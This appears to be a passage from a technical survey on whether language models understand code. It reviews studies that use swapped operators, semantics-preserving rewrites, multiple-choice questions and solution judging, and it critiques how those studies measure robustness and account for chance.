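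The test compared the probabilities each model gave to the two endings, rather than asking it to write one, and counted an answer as correct if the right ending was more probable. Every model tested this way, including several sizes of GPT-3 and CodeGen, scored zero. In two families trained mainly on ordinary text, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, the larger models preferred the wrong ending more strongly. The models trained on code showed no clear change with size. When the swapped functions weren't built into Python, the GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong ending, though less strongly.

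This method has a weakness as a test of understanding, because nobody asked the models for a correct program. The swapped version of a function is very rare in real code, so a model that gives it a low probability may be accurate.

Chat models, though, were asked directly which of two complete programs was more likely to be correct, once with the programs in each order. Anthropic's Claude models of the time chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. A model that couldn't tell the two programs apart would have scored about 50%, and so would one that always chose the first. Scores this far below chance mean that the models could tell the programs apart and consistently preferred the familiar one. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't trace the code in writing first, and the result doesn't show how models that can do so would perform.

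### A language with new rules

Two later studies go further and change the rules of the programming language itself. In both, the model predicts what a complete program will do when it runs, rather than filling a blank or fixing a bug, so the results are more relevant to understanding in general than to these two kinds of test.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, used a small language resembling C and put its full rules in the prompt, in mathematical notation. In one version the familiar operators trade meanings, so that `+` subtracts, `*` divides and `<` means "greater than". In another, unfamiliar letters from an ancient Caucasian script replace the operators and keywords. Take this fragment, with `x` equal to 6 and `y` equal to 3:

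```
if (x > y) { ans = x + y; } else { ans = x * y; }
```

Under the usual rules, `ans` is 9. Under the swapped rules, `>` means "less than", so `x > y` is false because 6 is not less than 3. The program then runs the second part, where `*` means division, and `ans` is 2.

The models first took a multiple-choice test in which they matched rules to English descriptions. Most got nearly everything right, so they could read the notation. They then predicted the final value of every variable. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for the simpler of the study's two notations. The short programs have a median of 19 lines, and the long ones, which another program generated at random, have a median of 794.

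| Model | Programs | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | Short | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Short | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini | Short | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 69 | 26 | 49 |

The last two columns give the study's most useful comparison. Both versions give the model new rules, but only the swapped operators conflict with what it learned in training. GPT-4o-mini followed the rules correctly in 38% of the short programs when the symbols were unfamiliar, and in 2% when familiar operators were swapped. Most of the difference probably comes from the model using the operators' usual meanings, since an inability to apply written rules can't explain it.

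The new rules barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on short programs, which shows that a model can set the habit aside. On the long programs it scored 26% with swapped operators, compared with 69% under the usual rules. It may still have applied the new rules correctly most of the time, since a single mistake can make the final result of a long calculation wrong. Scores also depended on the notation. QwQ 32B, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 71% on short programs with swapped operators in this notation and 7% in the other, which breaks the same rules into smaller steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

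In October 2026 the same group made a simpler version of the task, called PrEx. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) starts with 491 working programs and adds five broken copies of each. Each copy has one error: dividing by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, using an undeclared variable, or putting `break` or `continue` outside a loop. A model had to predict whether each of the 2,946 programs would run successfully and, if not, which numbered rule the program broke. The study tested only openly available models, and the table shows results for the three best, again in percent and for the simpler notation.

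| Model | Short: usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols | Long: usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |

Swapping operators lowers scores on short programs by only 18 to 22 points, but even a drop that small may reflect an almost complete failure to apply the new rules. The swap doesn't affect four of the five errors. A `break` outside a loop is still an error whatever `+` means, and the remainder operator keeps its meaning. Only division by zero looks different, because `*` now divides and the error appears as something like `3045 * 0`. A model that ignored the new rules would treat this as multiplication and predict that the program runs. It would be wrong on one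 program in six, or 16.7%, and could get all the others right. Marinov and colleagues do report that the models became worse at detecting division by zero under the swap.

New symbols were harder than swapped operators for most models on the short programs, the reverse of the earlier result. This may be because the new symbols replace `break` and `continue`, and the models became worst at identifying errors involving those keywords. Some wrong answers were nearly right. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly found a remainder after division by zero but got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

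### Missing understanding or a reasonable bet?

A model that writes `if balance < 0:` after `balance -= op` may be making a reasonable guess. A programmer who subtracts every deposit from a variable named `balance` has probably made a typo, and once the programmer fixes it, the usual line will be right. This is why so many of CodeGen 2's continuations worked when attached to the original beginning. Experienced programmers rely on convention in the same way, as Soloway and Ehrlich found, and this usually works.

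The bet is less sensible, however, when the model has the specification and is supposed to deliver a working program. The finished function reports an overdraft after a single deposit. A good human assistant who suspected a typo would correct the line or mention it, and Dinh and colleagues suggest that a coding tool should do the same. CodeGen could do neither because it could only add text at the end. But Kimi-K2 and the other models that adapted borrowed code could change the faulty line, and they left it unchanged about half the time or more.

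Following convention is no excuse when the prompt states the new rule. The line `len, print = print, len` is a deliberate swap, and rules that define `+` as subtraction make its meaning in that program clear. A model that adds anyway is wrong. Operators with unusual meanings also occur in real software, because Python and many other languages let programmers redefine `+` for new kinds of data.

Even so, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. GPT-4o correctly filled the blank with `|` but didn't correct `+` when it was already there, so whether it used that knowledge depended on the form of the question. Two testers who had each tried only one of these versions could have reached opposite conclusions about whether it understood the program.

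A correct answer on these tasks is stronger evidence than a wrong one, because habit leads to the wrong answer. A correct answer still isn't conclusive, since a model could learn from many such puzzles that the strange option is usually right. The remedy is again to pair each question with its ordinary version, here the one with `balance += op`, and give credit only if the model gets both right.

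## Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Testers can also edit a program without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable, reversing a condition and swapping its branches, or adding code that never runs, and then ask the model the same question again. Unlike redefining `+` or altering the start of a program, these edits don't require the model to change its answer. A model should repeat its first answer if it based that answer on what the program does, but it may not if it relied on familiar names or a familiar layout.

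### Four versions of one function

This function returns the cost of posting a parcel:

```
def fee(weight):
    if weight > 10:
        return 8
    else:
        return 5
```

The table shows the original and three edited versions, with the results for parcels weighing 12 and 3.

| Version | Condition | If true | Otherwise | `fee(12)` | `fee(3)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `weight > 10` | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
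| Comparison written the other way round | `10 < weight` | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Condition reversed and branches swapped | `weight <= 10` | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| `weight` and `10` exchanged | `10 > weight` | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The first two edits don't change what the program does. The last one makes light parcels expensive and heavy ones cheap, although it differs from the harmless `10 < weight` by one character.

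A tester needs both harmless and harmful edits, because a model that always predicted 8 for the heavier parcel, without reading the code, would pass every test that used a harmless edit. In *SCRBench* (2026), the harmless edits include renaming variables and adding code behind a condition that is never true, and the harmful ones replace arithmetic, logical or comparison operators.

The natural measure for the harmless edits is the share of originally correct answers that survive:

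survival = (questions answered correctly both before and after the edit) / (questions answered correctly before it)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After an edit to the programs, it still gets 60 of those 80 right, along with 10 that it got wrong before. Its accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 70%, but its survival rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

A model's accuracy can rise even when it loses many of the answers it used to get right. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models that write automatic checks for computer hardware designs. Renaming raised the accuracy of one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by 9.8 points, but the model lost 19.5% of its originally correct answers. Adding redundant brackets made it lose 27.0% of them.

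### Finishing a program after its branches swap

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, applied this idea to code completion. They took correct Python solutions from three collections of problems, including HumanEval, and made edits that each targeted one concept, such as the order in which code runs or how variables carry values. They checked that each edited program still passed its tests, then cut it and the original at the same place and had ten models finish both.

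The main example is a program that adds up numbers along a path through a triangle, always taking the larger of two neighbours. In the original, the model is given `if left > right:` (in simplified form) and has to write the code that adds `left`. In the rewritten version, it is given `if left <= right:` and has to add `right`. A model called StarCoder added `left` both times, so its second program always took the smaller number.

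Strictly speaking, only the complete programs behave the same way here. The model is given the part before the cut, where the condition has been reversed, so it must also reverse what it writes. The question is therefore much like the altered beginnings that Dinh and colleagues used, but fairer, because every question has a known and quite ordinary completion.

The table gives results for four of the models on the contest problems in CodeContests. Each figure is the percentage of questions a model passed with only one version, out of those it passed with at least one.

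| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Code Llama 34B | PaLM 2-S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give variables random names | 29.1 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| Shuffle names among the variables | 25.4 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 29.7 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 29.4 |
| Swap two independent statements | 13.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Give a reused variable a new name partway through | 34.1 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 18.3 |

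These figures include gains as well as losses, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't give the survival rate. In the example with 100 questions, the figure would be 30 out of 90, or 33%.

Larger models did better than smaller ones when names were changed, but hardly better when branches were swapped. Hooda and colleagues found a likely reason in StarCoder's training data, where `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Changing `>` to `<=` lowered StarCoder's success rate by 16.9 points, while the reverse change lowered it by only 1.5. The model seems to have been completing the more common version of the program, since a difficulty with swapped branches in themselves should have lowered success about equally in both directions. All of these models date from 2023 and are long out of date.

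### Finding the same fault twice

*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested only one step of repair, finding the fault. The researchers started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs and inserted single-line faults, such as a loop that runs one step too far or an operator swapped for another. Ten models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received each program with its specification and had to name the faulty line.

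Whenever a model found the fault in a program, the researchers edited the program without changing what it does and asked the same model again, without showing it the earlier exchange. They added code that never runs, misleading comments or misleading variable names, changed the order of functions in the Java programs, and combined some of these edits. The models found the fault again in 22% of cases overall. The rate was 29.0% with misleading variable names, 25.6% with misleading comments and 20.4% with code that never runs.

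In one example, a program places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, but a fault makes it check one diagonal a row short. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the fault. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function `howManyQueens`, renamed the board `final_result` and added a comment saying that the code counts queens. Claude now blamed the line `result.append(list())`, which they count as a failure. As printed, however, that line stores an empty list where an arrangement of queens should go. Unless code omitted from the example fills in the list later, Claude had found a second real fault.

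The scoring may have added to the losses because it compared line numbers. Adding code or moving functions changes the number of the faulty line. If the models had to count the lines themselves, a model could have recognised the right line but given the wrong number. Miscounting would help explain why moving functions caused an 83% drop, and why 56% of the faults that models found were in the first quarter of a program and only 6% in the last. It can't be the whole explanation, since renaming variables doesn't move any lines.

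### Lucky first answers

Keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly creates another problem, because some of those answers were lucky and the luck won't always repeat. If a model tries to find 100 faults and then tries again with exactly the same programs, it may miss some that it found the first time.

| Kind of fault | Number | Chance of finding it each time | Found the first time | Found both times |
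|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Hard | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 40 | 30 |

The survival rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, even though nobody has edited anything. The model hasn't become worse either. If it were tested on all the faults again, it would still find about 40, because it would also find about 10 of the uncertain ones it missed the first time. The survival rate leaves out those 10 because the tester has already discarded them.

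In general, if *p* is the chance of a correct answer to each question, and the attempts are independent, the survival to expect from simply asking again is:

expected survival = Σ*p*² / Σ*p*

If every question is equally hard, the survival rate from repetition equals *p*, the model's ordinary accuracy. The simple average of the published first-attempt scores in Haroon and colleagues' study is about 26%, so under this assumption repeating the question would give a survival rate of about 26%, not far above the 22% they observed after the edits. The true figure for repetition is probably higher, because some faults are surely easier than others. But the calculation shows how much of the 78% loss could be chance when first-attempt accuracy is this low.

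The results for repeated edits raise the same doubt. In Python programs, average survival was 42.9% after one edit and 29.3% after eight, a fall of about 1.9 points per extra edit. Extending that trend back to zero edits gives about 45%, and the same calculation for Java gives about 17%. Survival without edits should be 100% if the models' first answers were reliable. Either the first edit lowers survival far more than the next seven combined, or many of the answers would have changed without any edit.

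A control run can separate these explanations. The tester uses one run to choose the questions, then asks them again in both original and edited form. Luck in the first run affects both later runs equally, so the difference between them is the effect of the edit. If survival were 75% with the original programs and 60% with the edited ones, the edit would have lowered survival by 15 points, not 40. Haroon and colleagues don't report a run like this.

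Some testers switch off the randomness in a model's answers, so asking the same question again would nearly always produce the same answer, even if it was correct only by luck. The control then needs a trivial change outside the code, such as different wording in the instructions.

Another solution is to keep all the questions, including those the model got wrong, and compare losses with gains. McNemar's test computes (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains). Repeating the 100 questions above would produce about 10 losses and 10 gains, for a value of about zero. An edit that produced 30 losses and 10 gains would give a value of 10, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than twice in 1,000 tries.

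Luck can explain little of the strongest recent models' performance. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested whether three of these models could find faults without tools, before and after edits that didn't change what the program did.

| Model | Original programs | Edited programs |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

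Luna 6 found 98.2% of the faults in the original programs and missed 1.8%. Even if it found all the missed faults after the edits, it must still have found at least 96.6% of the faults it had found before (94.9 of the 98.2 percentage points). The programs and faults differ from those of Haroon and colleagues, so comparing the two survival rates doesn't directly measure progress, but a loss of 78% is not typical of current models.

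The edits that still lowered accuracy made ordinary loops more explicit and wrapped conditions in double negatives. Accuracy fell by 2.1 to 3.8 points for Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, and in about 70% of the new errors the models blamed a doubly negated condition. A condition like `not (not (n > 3))` is correct but looks like a mistake. Adding useless code that increased the line count by 400% made almost no difference.

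### Predicting the output of a rewritten program

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) gave models a Python function and an input and asked what the function would return. The questions came from LiveCodeBench, which has 479 based on contest programs, and CRUXEval, which has 800 based on short functions written by a language model. They edited the functions in five ways: renaming variables, writing comparisons the other way round, swapping branches, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and partly unrolling loops. Partly unrolling a loop over five items, for example, means stopping it after four and adding a copy of its contents for the fifth.

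The first version of the study tested six small models. The latest version also tests GPT-5.2, which answered 97.1% of the original LiveCodeBench questions correctly, and Gemini 3, which answered all of them correctly. It still reports large performance drops after loop unrolling, loop conversion and branch swapping, with drops of up to 70% for the strongest models.

These drops probably come mostly from how the study calculates its scores. Each score is a share of the whole benchmark, but loop unrolling can't be applied to a program without a loop, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't say how many programs each edit applied to. After unrolling, almost every model, strong or weak, scored about 0.3 times its original score. This would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures. A model that the edit didn't affect would then fall from 100% to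 30%.

The first version of the study supports this explanation. In it, unrolling lowered the LiveCodeBench score of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, from 62% to 60%, while loop conversion lowered it to 57% and branch swapping to 55%. Other testers have avoided the problem by dropping edits that rarely apply. *SCRBench*, for instance, left out an edit that would have changed only 3 of its 418 programs.

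Some models also solved questions after the edits that they had failed before. On CRUXEval, Gemini 3 correctly answered 76.8% of the original questions, and another 14.4% only after renaming. New names shouldn't help a model that works from what the program does, but extra attempts alone would produce some new correct answers. Each program could have two renamed versions, and a model could have up to five attempts at each and was told whenever its answer was wrong.

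Telling a model that its first answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong reveals the right answer. In one of the study's examples, a function checks whether "a" is made up of the first letters of "an" and "apple". GraniteCode, a small model, answered "True", then switched to "False" after being told this was wrong. Its explanation gave the first letters as "an", but they are "aa". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska nevertheless present this as an example of sound reasoning.

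Two other studies of output prediction show the size of the effect more clearly. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, also rewrote the CRUXEval programs and applied McNemar's test to the results. For the "Rewritten" column, they reversed comparisons, swapped branches, converted loops and added dead code. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

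| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

GPT-5.2's drop of about 23 points stands out and is much too large to be luck, but changing only the prompt lowered its score by almost exactly as much. In a separate experiment, Spiess and colleagues left the programs unchanged but told models to track types carefully and to report any error the program would cause. GPT-5.2's score on the original questions fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. Its 99% may therefore have depended on the particular combination of prompt and program, and the edits to the code may have had no special effect.

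The two groups also report different scores on the original CRUXEval questions. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska measured 86.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.8% for Gemini 3, while Spiess and colleagues measured 99.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The difference between test set-ups, up to 22 points, is larger than most reported effects of rewriting code.

The other study covers older models but has a cleaner design. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, most from 2024, on all the questions, not just those the models had first answered correctly. It averaged three answers per question, which should largely cancel out luck. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered directly.

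| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Give functions and variables neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Rewrite conditions in a roundabout form | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Add useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three | 13.2 | 15.5 |

Renaming lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval because LiveCodeBench functions have meaningful names, while every CRUXEval function is already called `f`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.8 points on LiveCodeBench after the renaming. These models were evidently using names to predict results, though most of their correct answers stayed correct without them.

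### When the rewritten program is harder for everyone

An edit that doesn't change what a program does can still make it harder to read. People rely on names too, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 study of programmers titled *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*. An unrolled loop gives the reader more lines to follow, and most programmers would at first believe a misleading comment.

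Code that is harder to read may take longer to understand without changing the reader's answer, as it did for the advanced programmers in 1982. Similarly, in *CodeCrash*, models that reason at length withstood most of the edits better than the others but used two to three times as many tokens. If a test allows too little reasoning, a model that only needs more tokens may appear unable to follow the program. Lam and colleagues allowed only 200 tokens for a direct answer, which leaves little room to trace a program step by step.

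Access to tools has the opposite effect. An agent that can run Python could find the output of every harmless version of `fee` by executing it, so its answers would stay correct after every edit even if it didn't understand the function. Running the program helps less with finding a fault, but an agent could still compare the program's outputs with the specification to narrow the search. For this kind of test, results with tools therefore don't measure the same thing as results without them.

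Accuracy may also fall because the model no longer recognises a program it had memorised. Chen and colleagues made the same edits to newer programs, which helps to separate lost recall from difficulty with the new form.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the tester counts as behaviour. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) applies eight kinds of rewriting to faulty Java programs and asks models to repair them. Some rewrites add logging, which can make a program print extra messages. The benchmark's tests check only the values that functions return, so these messages don't affect the results. But printing is also part of what a program does, and a model that removed the messages while fixing the bug would not necessarily have misunderstood the code.

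## Whether choosing, writing and predicting agree

A tester can also keep the program the same and change the task. Someone who knows what `largest` does can fill in a blank in it, write it from a description, predict that it returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 5, and reject a version that starts with `best = 0`. If a model succeeds at all four tasks on some programs and fails at all four on others, it probably uses the same knowledge for all four.

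Agreement between choosing, writing and predicting isn't certain evidence that a model understands code, because short or famous programs are easier in all three tasks. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because each task requires something different. Choosing requires a model not to favour a particular answer letter, while predicting requires it to track values correctly through many steps. Guessing also scores 25% with four options and 50% on a yes-or-no judgement, but almost nothing when the model has to write code.

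An example comes from Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code*. The program works like this one, which has different names and messages:

```
text = input("Number: ")
try:
    print(int(text) / len(text))
except ZeroDivisionError:
    print("Cannot divide by zero")
```

If the user types 0, the program divides 0 by the length of the text "0", which is 1, and prints 0.0. ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, chose the error message instead, although it correctly explained the program line by line and wrote a correct version from a description. The program's last line can never run, because an empty input would cause a different error before the division. But a reader who sees a zero and a guard against dividing by zero will naturally assume they are related.

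Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4*, compared three generations of models on this program. GPT-3 couldn't explain the program, write it or answer the question about it. GPT-3.5 failed only at the question, and GPT-4 did all three. Savelka and colleagues argue that a student who could explain and write the program would certainly answer the question correctly. That may be so, but the tasks aren't equally hard, because a model can explain or write this program one line at a time, while the question requires following a particular value through it.

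### Questions from programming courses

The program introduces a study of 530 multiple-choice questions from three Python courses. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 87.1% of the completion questions, which ask for the end of a sentence or a missing piece of code, and 60.1% of the rest. In *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored 96.9% and 81.3% on the same two groups of questions.

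Of the 96 completion questions in the GPT-4 study, 13 have a blank in a piece of code and 83 ask for the end of a sentence. Of those 83, 56 contain no code. One begins "The '**' operator:" and the answer is that it performs exponentiation. The table covers only the questions that contain code.

| What the question asks for | Questions | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing code | 13 | 11 (85%) | 12 (92%) |
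| The end of a sentence | 27 | 22 (81%) | 25 (93%) |
| The program's output | 110 | 53 (48%) | 86 (78%) |
| Whether a statement is true | 23 | 10 (43%) | 13 (57%) |
| Which statement is true or false | 26 | 11 (42%) | 16 (62%) |
| Something else | 159 | 106 (67%) | 139 (87%) |

The gap remains when the plain-language questions are excluded. Among questions with code, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 82.5% of the completion questions and 56.6% of the others, while GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5% and 79.9%. GPT-4's gap is smaller, and chance alone would produce one as large about one time in twenty.

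Savelka and colleagues expected this result because developers train these models mainly to continue text. That may be part of the reason, but the completion questions could also just be easier. One asks for the missing condition in a function named `is_negative`, which should return true for negative numbers:

- `not (num > 0)`
- `num > 0`
- `num <= 0`
- `num < 0`

The function's name nearly reveals the answer. The first and third options also mean the same thing, so a test-taker who knows that only one option is correct can reject both. By contrast, in a question about output, a loop inserts 1, 2 and 3 in turn at the front of a list, and the solver has to track the list through three steps to find the answer, 3, 2, 1.

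Students' scores on the same questions would help to distinguish between the explanations. The students tested by Lister and colleagues in 2004 generally found missing-code questions harder than questions about results, the opposite of the models' order. That suggests that blanks aren't inherently easier, but the 2004 questions were also better made. A cleaner test would use each function twice, once with a blank and once with a question about its output.

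The prompt, which restricted GPT-4 to giving only the answer, may also have widened the gap. That restriction is a bigger handicap for tracing a loop than for recognising a familiar condition. When Savelka and colleagues later let the model explain its reasoning, it corrected some of its mistakes.

The researchers also examined the 67 questions with code that GPT-4 got wrong. In 19, the model seemed to go wrong over several steps of reasoning, and in 14 its answers were inconsistent. Another 13 questions were arguably ambiguous, and GPT-4 got another 8 right once the researchers allowed some randomness in its answers. In the last 13, it sometimes answered based on what the code was apparently meant to do. For example, one program's final line, which would have printed the result, was disabled by turning it into a comment, but GPT-4 answered as if the line still ran.

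In one of the inconsistent answers, GPT-4's choice contradicted the code it wrote. It was asked whether `not (mag < 5)` would correctly fill a blank at a point where the program had already handled values of 6 and above. GPT-4 rejected the expression for including those values, then recommended `mag >= 5.0`, which accepts the same numbers.

### Writing and choosing the same functions

CodeMMLU's completion questions allow a closer comparison, because they are adapted from HumanEval problems, which models normally answer by writing the function. Nguyen Manh and colleagues found that models often wrote a correct function but chose a wrong one for the same problem, or the reverse, and concluded that code-writing tests may overestimate a model's understanding.

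The paper lists both scores for ten openly available models, and the table compares six of them, in percent. The second score is the average of four runs, with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn.

| Model | Wrote a correct function | Chose the correct function |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (v1.5) | 43.2 | 54.6 |
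| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 56.1 | 53.7 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 72.0 | 54.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.2 | 58.1 |

The correlation between the two scores across all ten models is about 0.38, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Ten models are too few to rule out either no relation or a strong one.

Position bias alone could produce weak agreement on individual questions. A model that fully understood 60% of the functions but always answered B would be right only when the tester had made B the correct option, whether or not it could write the function. Several of these models came close to this, so the agreement between their answers is weak evidence of how much they understand.

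Two unrelated sets of answers would still agree fairly often, so an agreement rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Phind-CodeLlama wrote 72.0% of the functions correctly and chose the correct answer on 54.6% of the problems. If the two results were unrelated, it would still get both right or both wrong on 52% of the problems.

Guessing also complicates the comparison. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Mixtral's 58.1% would then correspond to knowing about 44% of the answers. That is close to the 40.2% it could write, although its raw scores differ by 18 points.

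The format explanation is harder to apply to GPT-4o, because its position bias was mild. It wrote 90.2% of the functions correctly but chose the correct option only 75.0% of the time on average, and 80.5% when that option was in the position where the model did best. When the prompt included a solved example, it scored 86.6% on the completion questions, which removes most of the difference. Memorisation can't easily explain the remainder either, since a model that had memorised the public solution could also recognise it among the options.

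These results show that a score on one form of the test is a poor substitute for a score on the other, but they don't establish that writing tests overstate understanding. The CodeReviewQA results, in which a small model wrote many more revisions than it could locate, are ambiguous in the same way.

A later study, *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025), appears to have found the opposite. To monitor models during training with less compute, the study turned HumanEval into a choice between each correct function and a version with a bug. It calculated the probability a model gave to each function, adjusted for length, and counted the more probable one as the model's choice, so the model never had to answer with a letter.

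Researchers tested eight models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters at several points in their training, using problems in six programming languages. The correlation between a model's writing and choosing scores over its training averaged 0.86. The choosing test took less than a minute on one graphics processor, compared with almost two hours for the writing test.

But a model usually improves at many things during training, so two scores can rise together without measuring the same ability. In another version of the test, Hangya and colleagues replaced the buggy functions with correct solutions to other problems, which a model can reject just by noticing that they solve a different problem. This version barely requires checking the code, but its correlation with writing scores was still 0.86, as high as for the version that depends on finding a bug.

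The two studies compare different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Nguyen Manh and colleagues looked at whether a model succeeds on the same problems in both forms, while Hangya and colleagues looked at whether its overall scores rise and fall together. Overall scores may be enough to judge whether training is going well, but they aren't enough to judge whether a model knows what a particular function does.

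### Predicting what happens when code runs

CodeMMLU also has 6,006 questions about what happens when a program runs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 58.3%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 57.8% and Llama 3.1 405B at 57.1%. GPT-4o scored 51.3%. Claude, GPT-4o and o3-mini each scored lower on these questions than on the other three coding tasks.

Most of the options in the prediction task are verdicts from a programming contest, such as "Runtime Error" and "Time Limit Exceeded", rather than outputs. Whether a program runs out of time depends on the limit, the computer and the size of the input as well as on the code, so a model could follow the program perfectly and still have to guess. The results therefore may not mean that models can complete and repair programs without being able to trace their execution.

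Many of the other scores, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's 3.3%, are far below chance, probably because the scorer again couldn't read most of the answers.

Newer models are much better at predicting the outputs of short functions, as Spiess and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. However, GPT-5.2's score depended heavily on the prompt. CodeMMLU's results are therefore weak evidence that models are generally worse at prediction than at the other tasks.

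### Judging other solutions

A model can also classify a finished program as correct or incorrect. This resembles multiple choice, but the model receives one solution at a time, so it can't find the answer by comparing options.

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied incorrect programs that language models had written and that passed a weak check, such as 10% of the tests. In one example, a function is supposed to report whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The incorrect version compares each string only with itself, so it returns true for any list that isn't empty.

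For each problem, the researchers collected five correct programs and five wrong ones and had models judge whether each was correct. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their mistakes were mostly accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and didn't have this tendency.

When predicting a wrong program's output, the models other than GPT-4 often gave the correct program's output instead. The researchers had removed the problem description, so the models must have inferred the program's purpose from the code and based their answers on that. This is strong evidence of habit by the working definition, because the prediction stayed the same when the program's behaviour changed.

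The models also did badly at repair. They were told only that a program was wrong, not which test it had failed, and for most problems they were less likely to fix it than to write a correct one from scratch. In the best result, DeepSeek-Coder did better at repairing than at writing from scratch on 35 of 81 HumanEval problems.

Gu and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a model solved a problem and how well it judged programs for that problem, and only a weak relation for prediction and repair. If writing and judging drew on the same knowledge, models should judge best on the problems they usually solve. Noise partly explains the result. With ten programs per problem, a model that was right 60% of the time could easily score anywhere from 30% to 90% on a given problem, which is enough random variation to hide a real relation. The wrong programs were also ones to which a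 model had assigned high probability, which makes them unusually hard for models to reject.

In individual cases, a model's choice can still conflict with the code it writes. GPT-3.5 approved a bracket-checking function that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets, so the function would have accepted `><`. When asked to write the function, the model correctly required each opening bracket to come before its closing one.

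*CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test, built from 1,860 solutions that 16 models wrote for 457 programming problems. In one problem, the task is to find the number no greater than *x* whose digits have the largest sum. A wrong solution lowers the first digit that isn't 9 and changes all the later digits to 9. This works for both examples in the problem, turning 100 into 99 and 521 into 499. But it turns 499 into 399, and the correct answer is 499.

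In the easiest version of the test, a model has to say whether a program is correct, can't start because of a syntax error, or has some other fault. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time, but always answering "some other fault" would be right 81.2% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 80.1% of the time but did better than GPT-4o on macro F1 (50.8 against 38.2), which gives each of the three answers equal weight.

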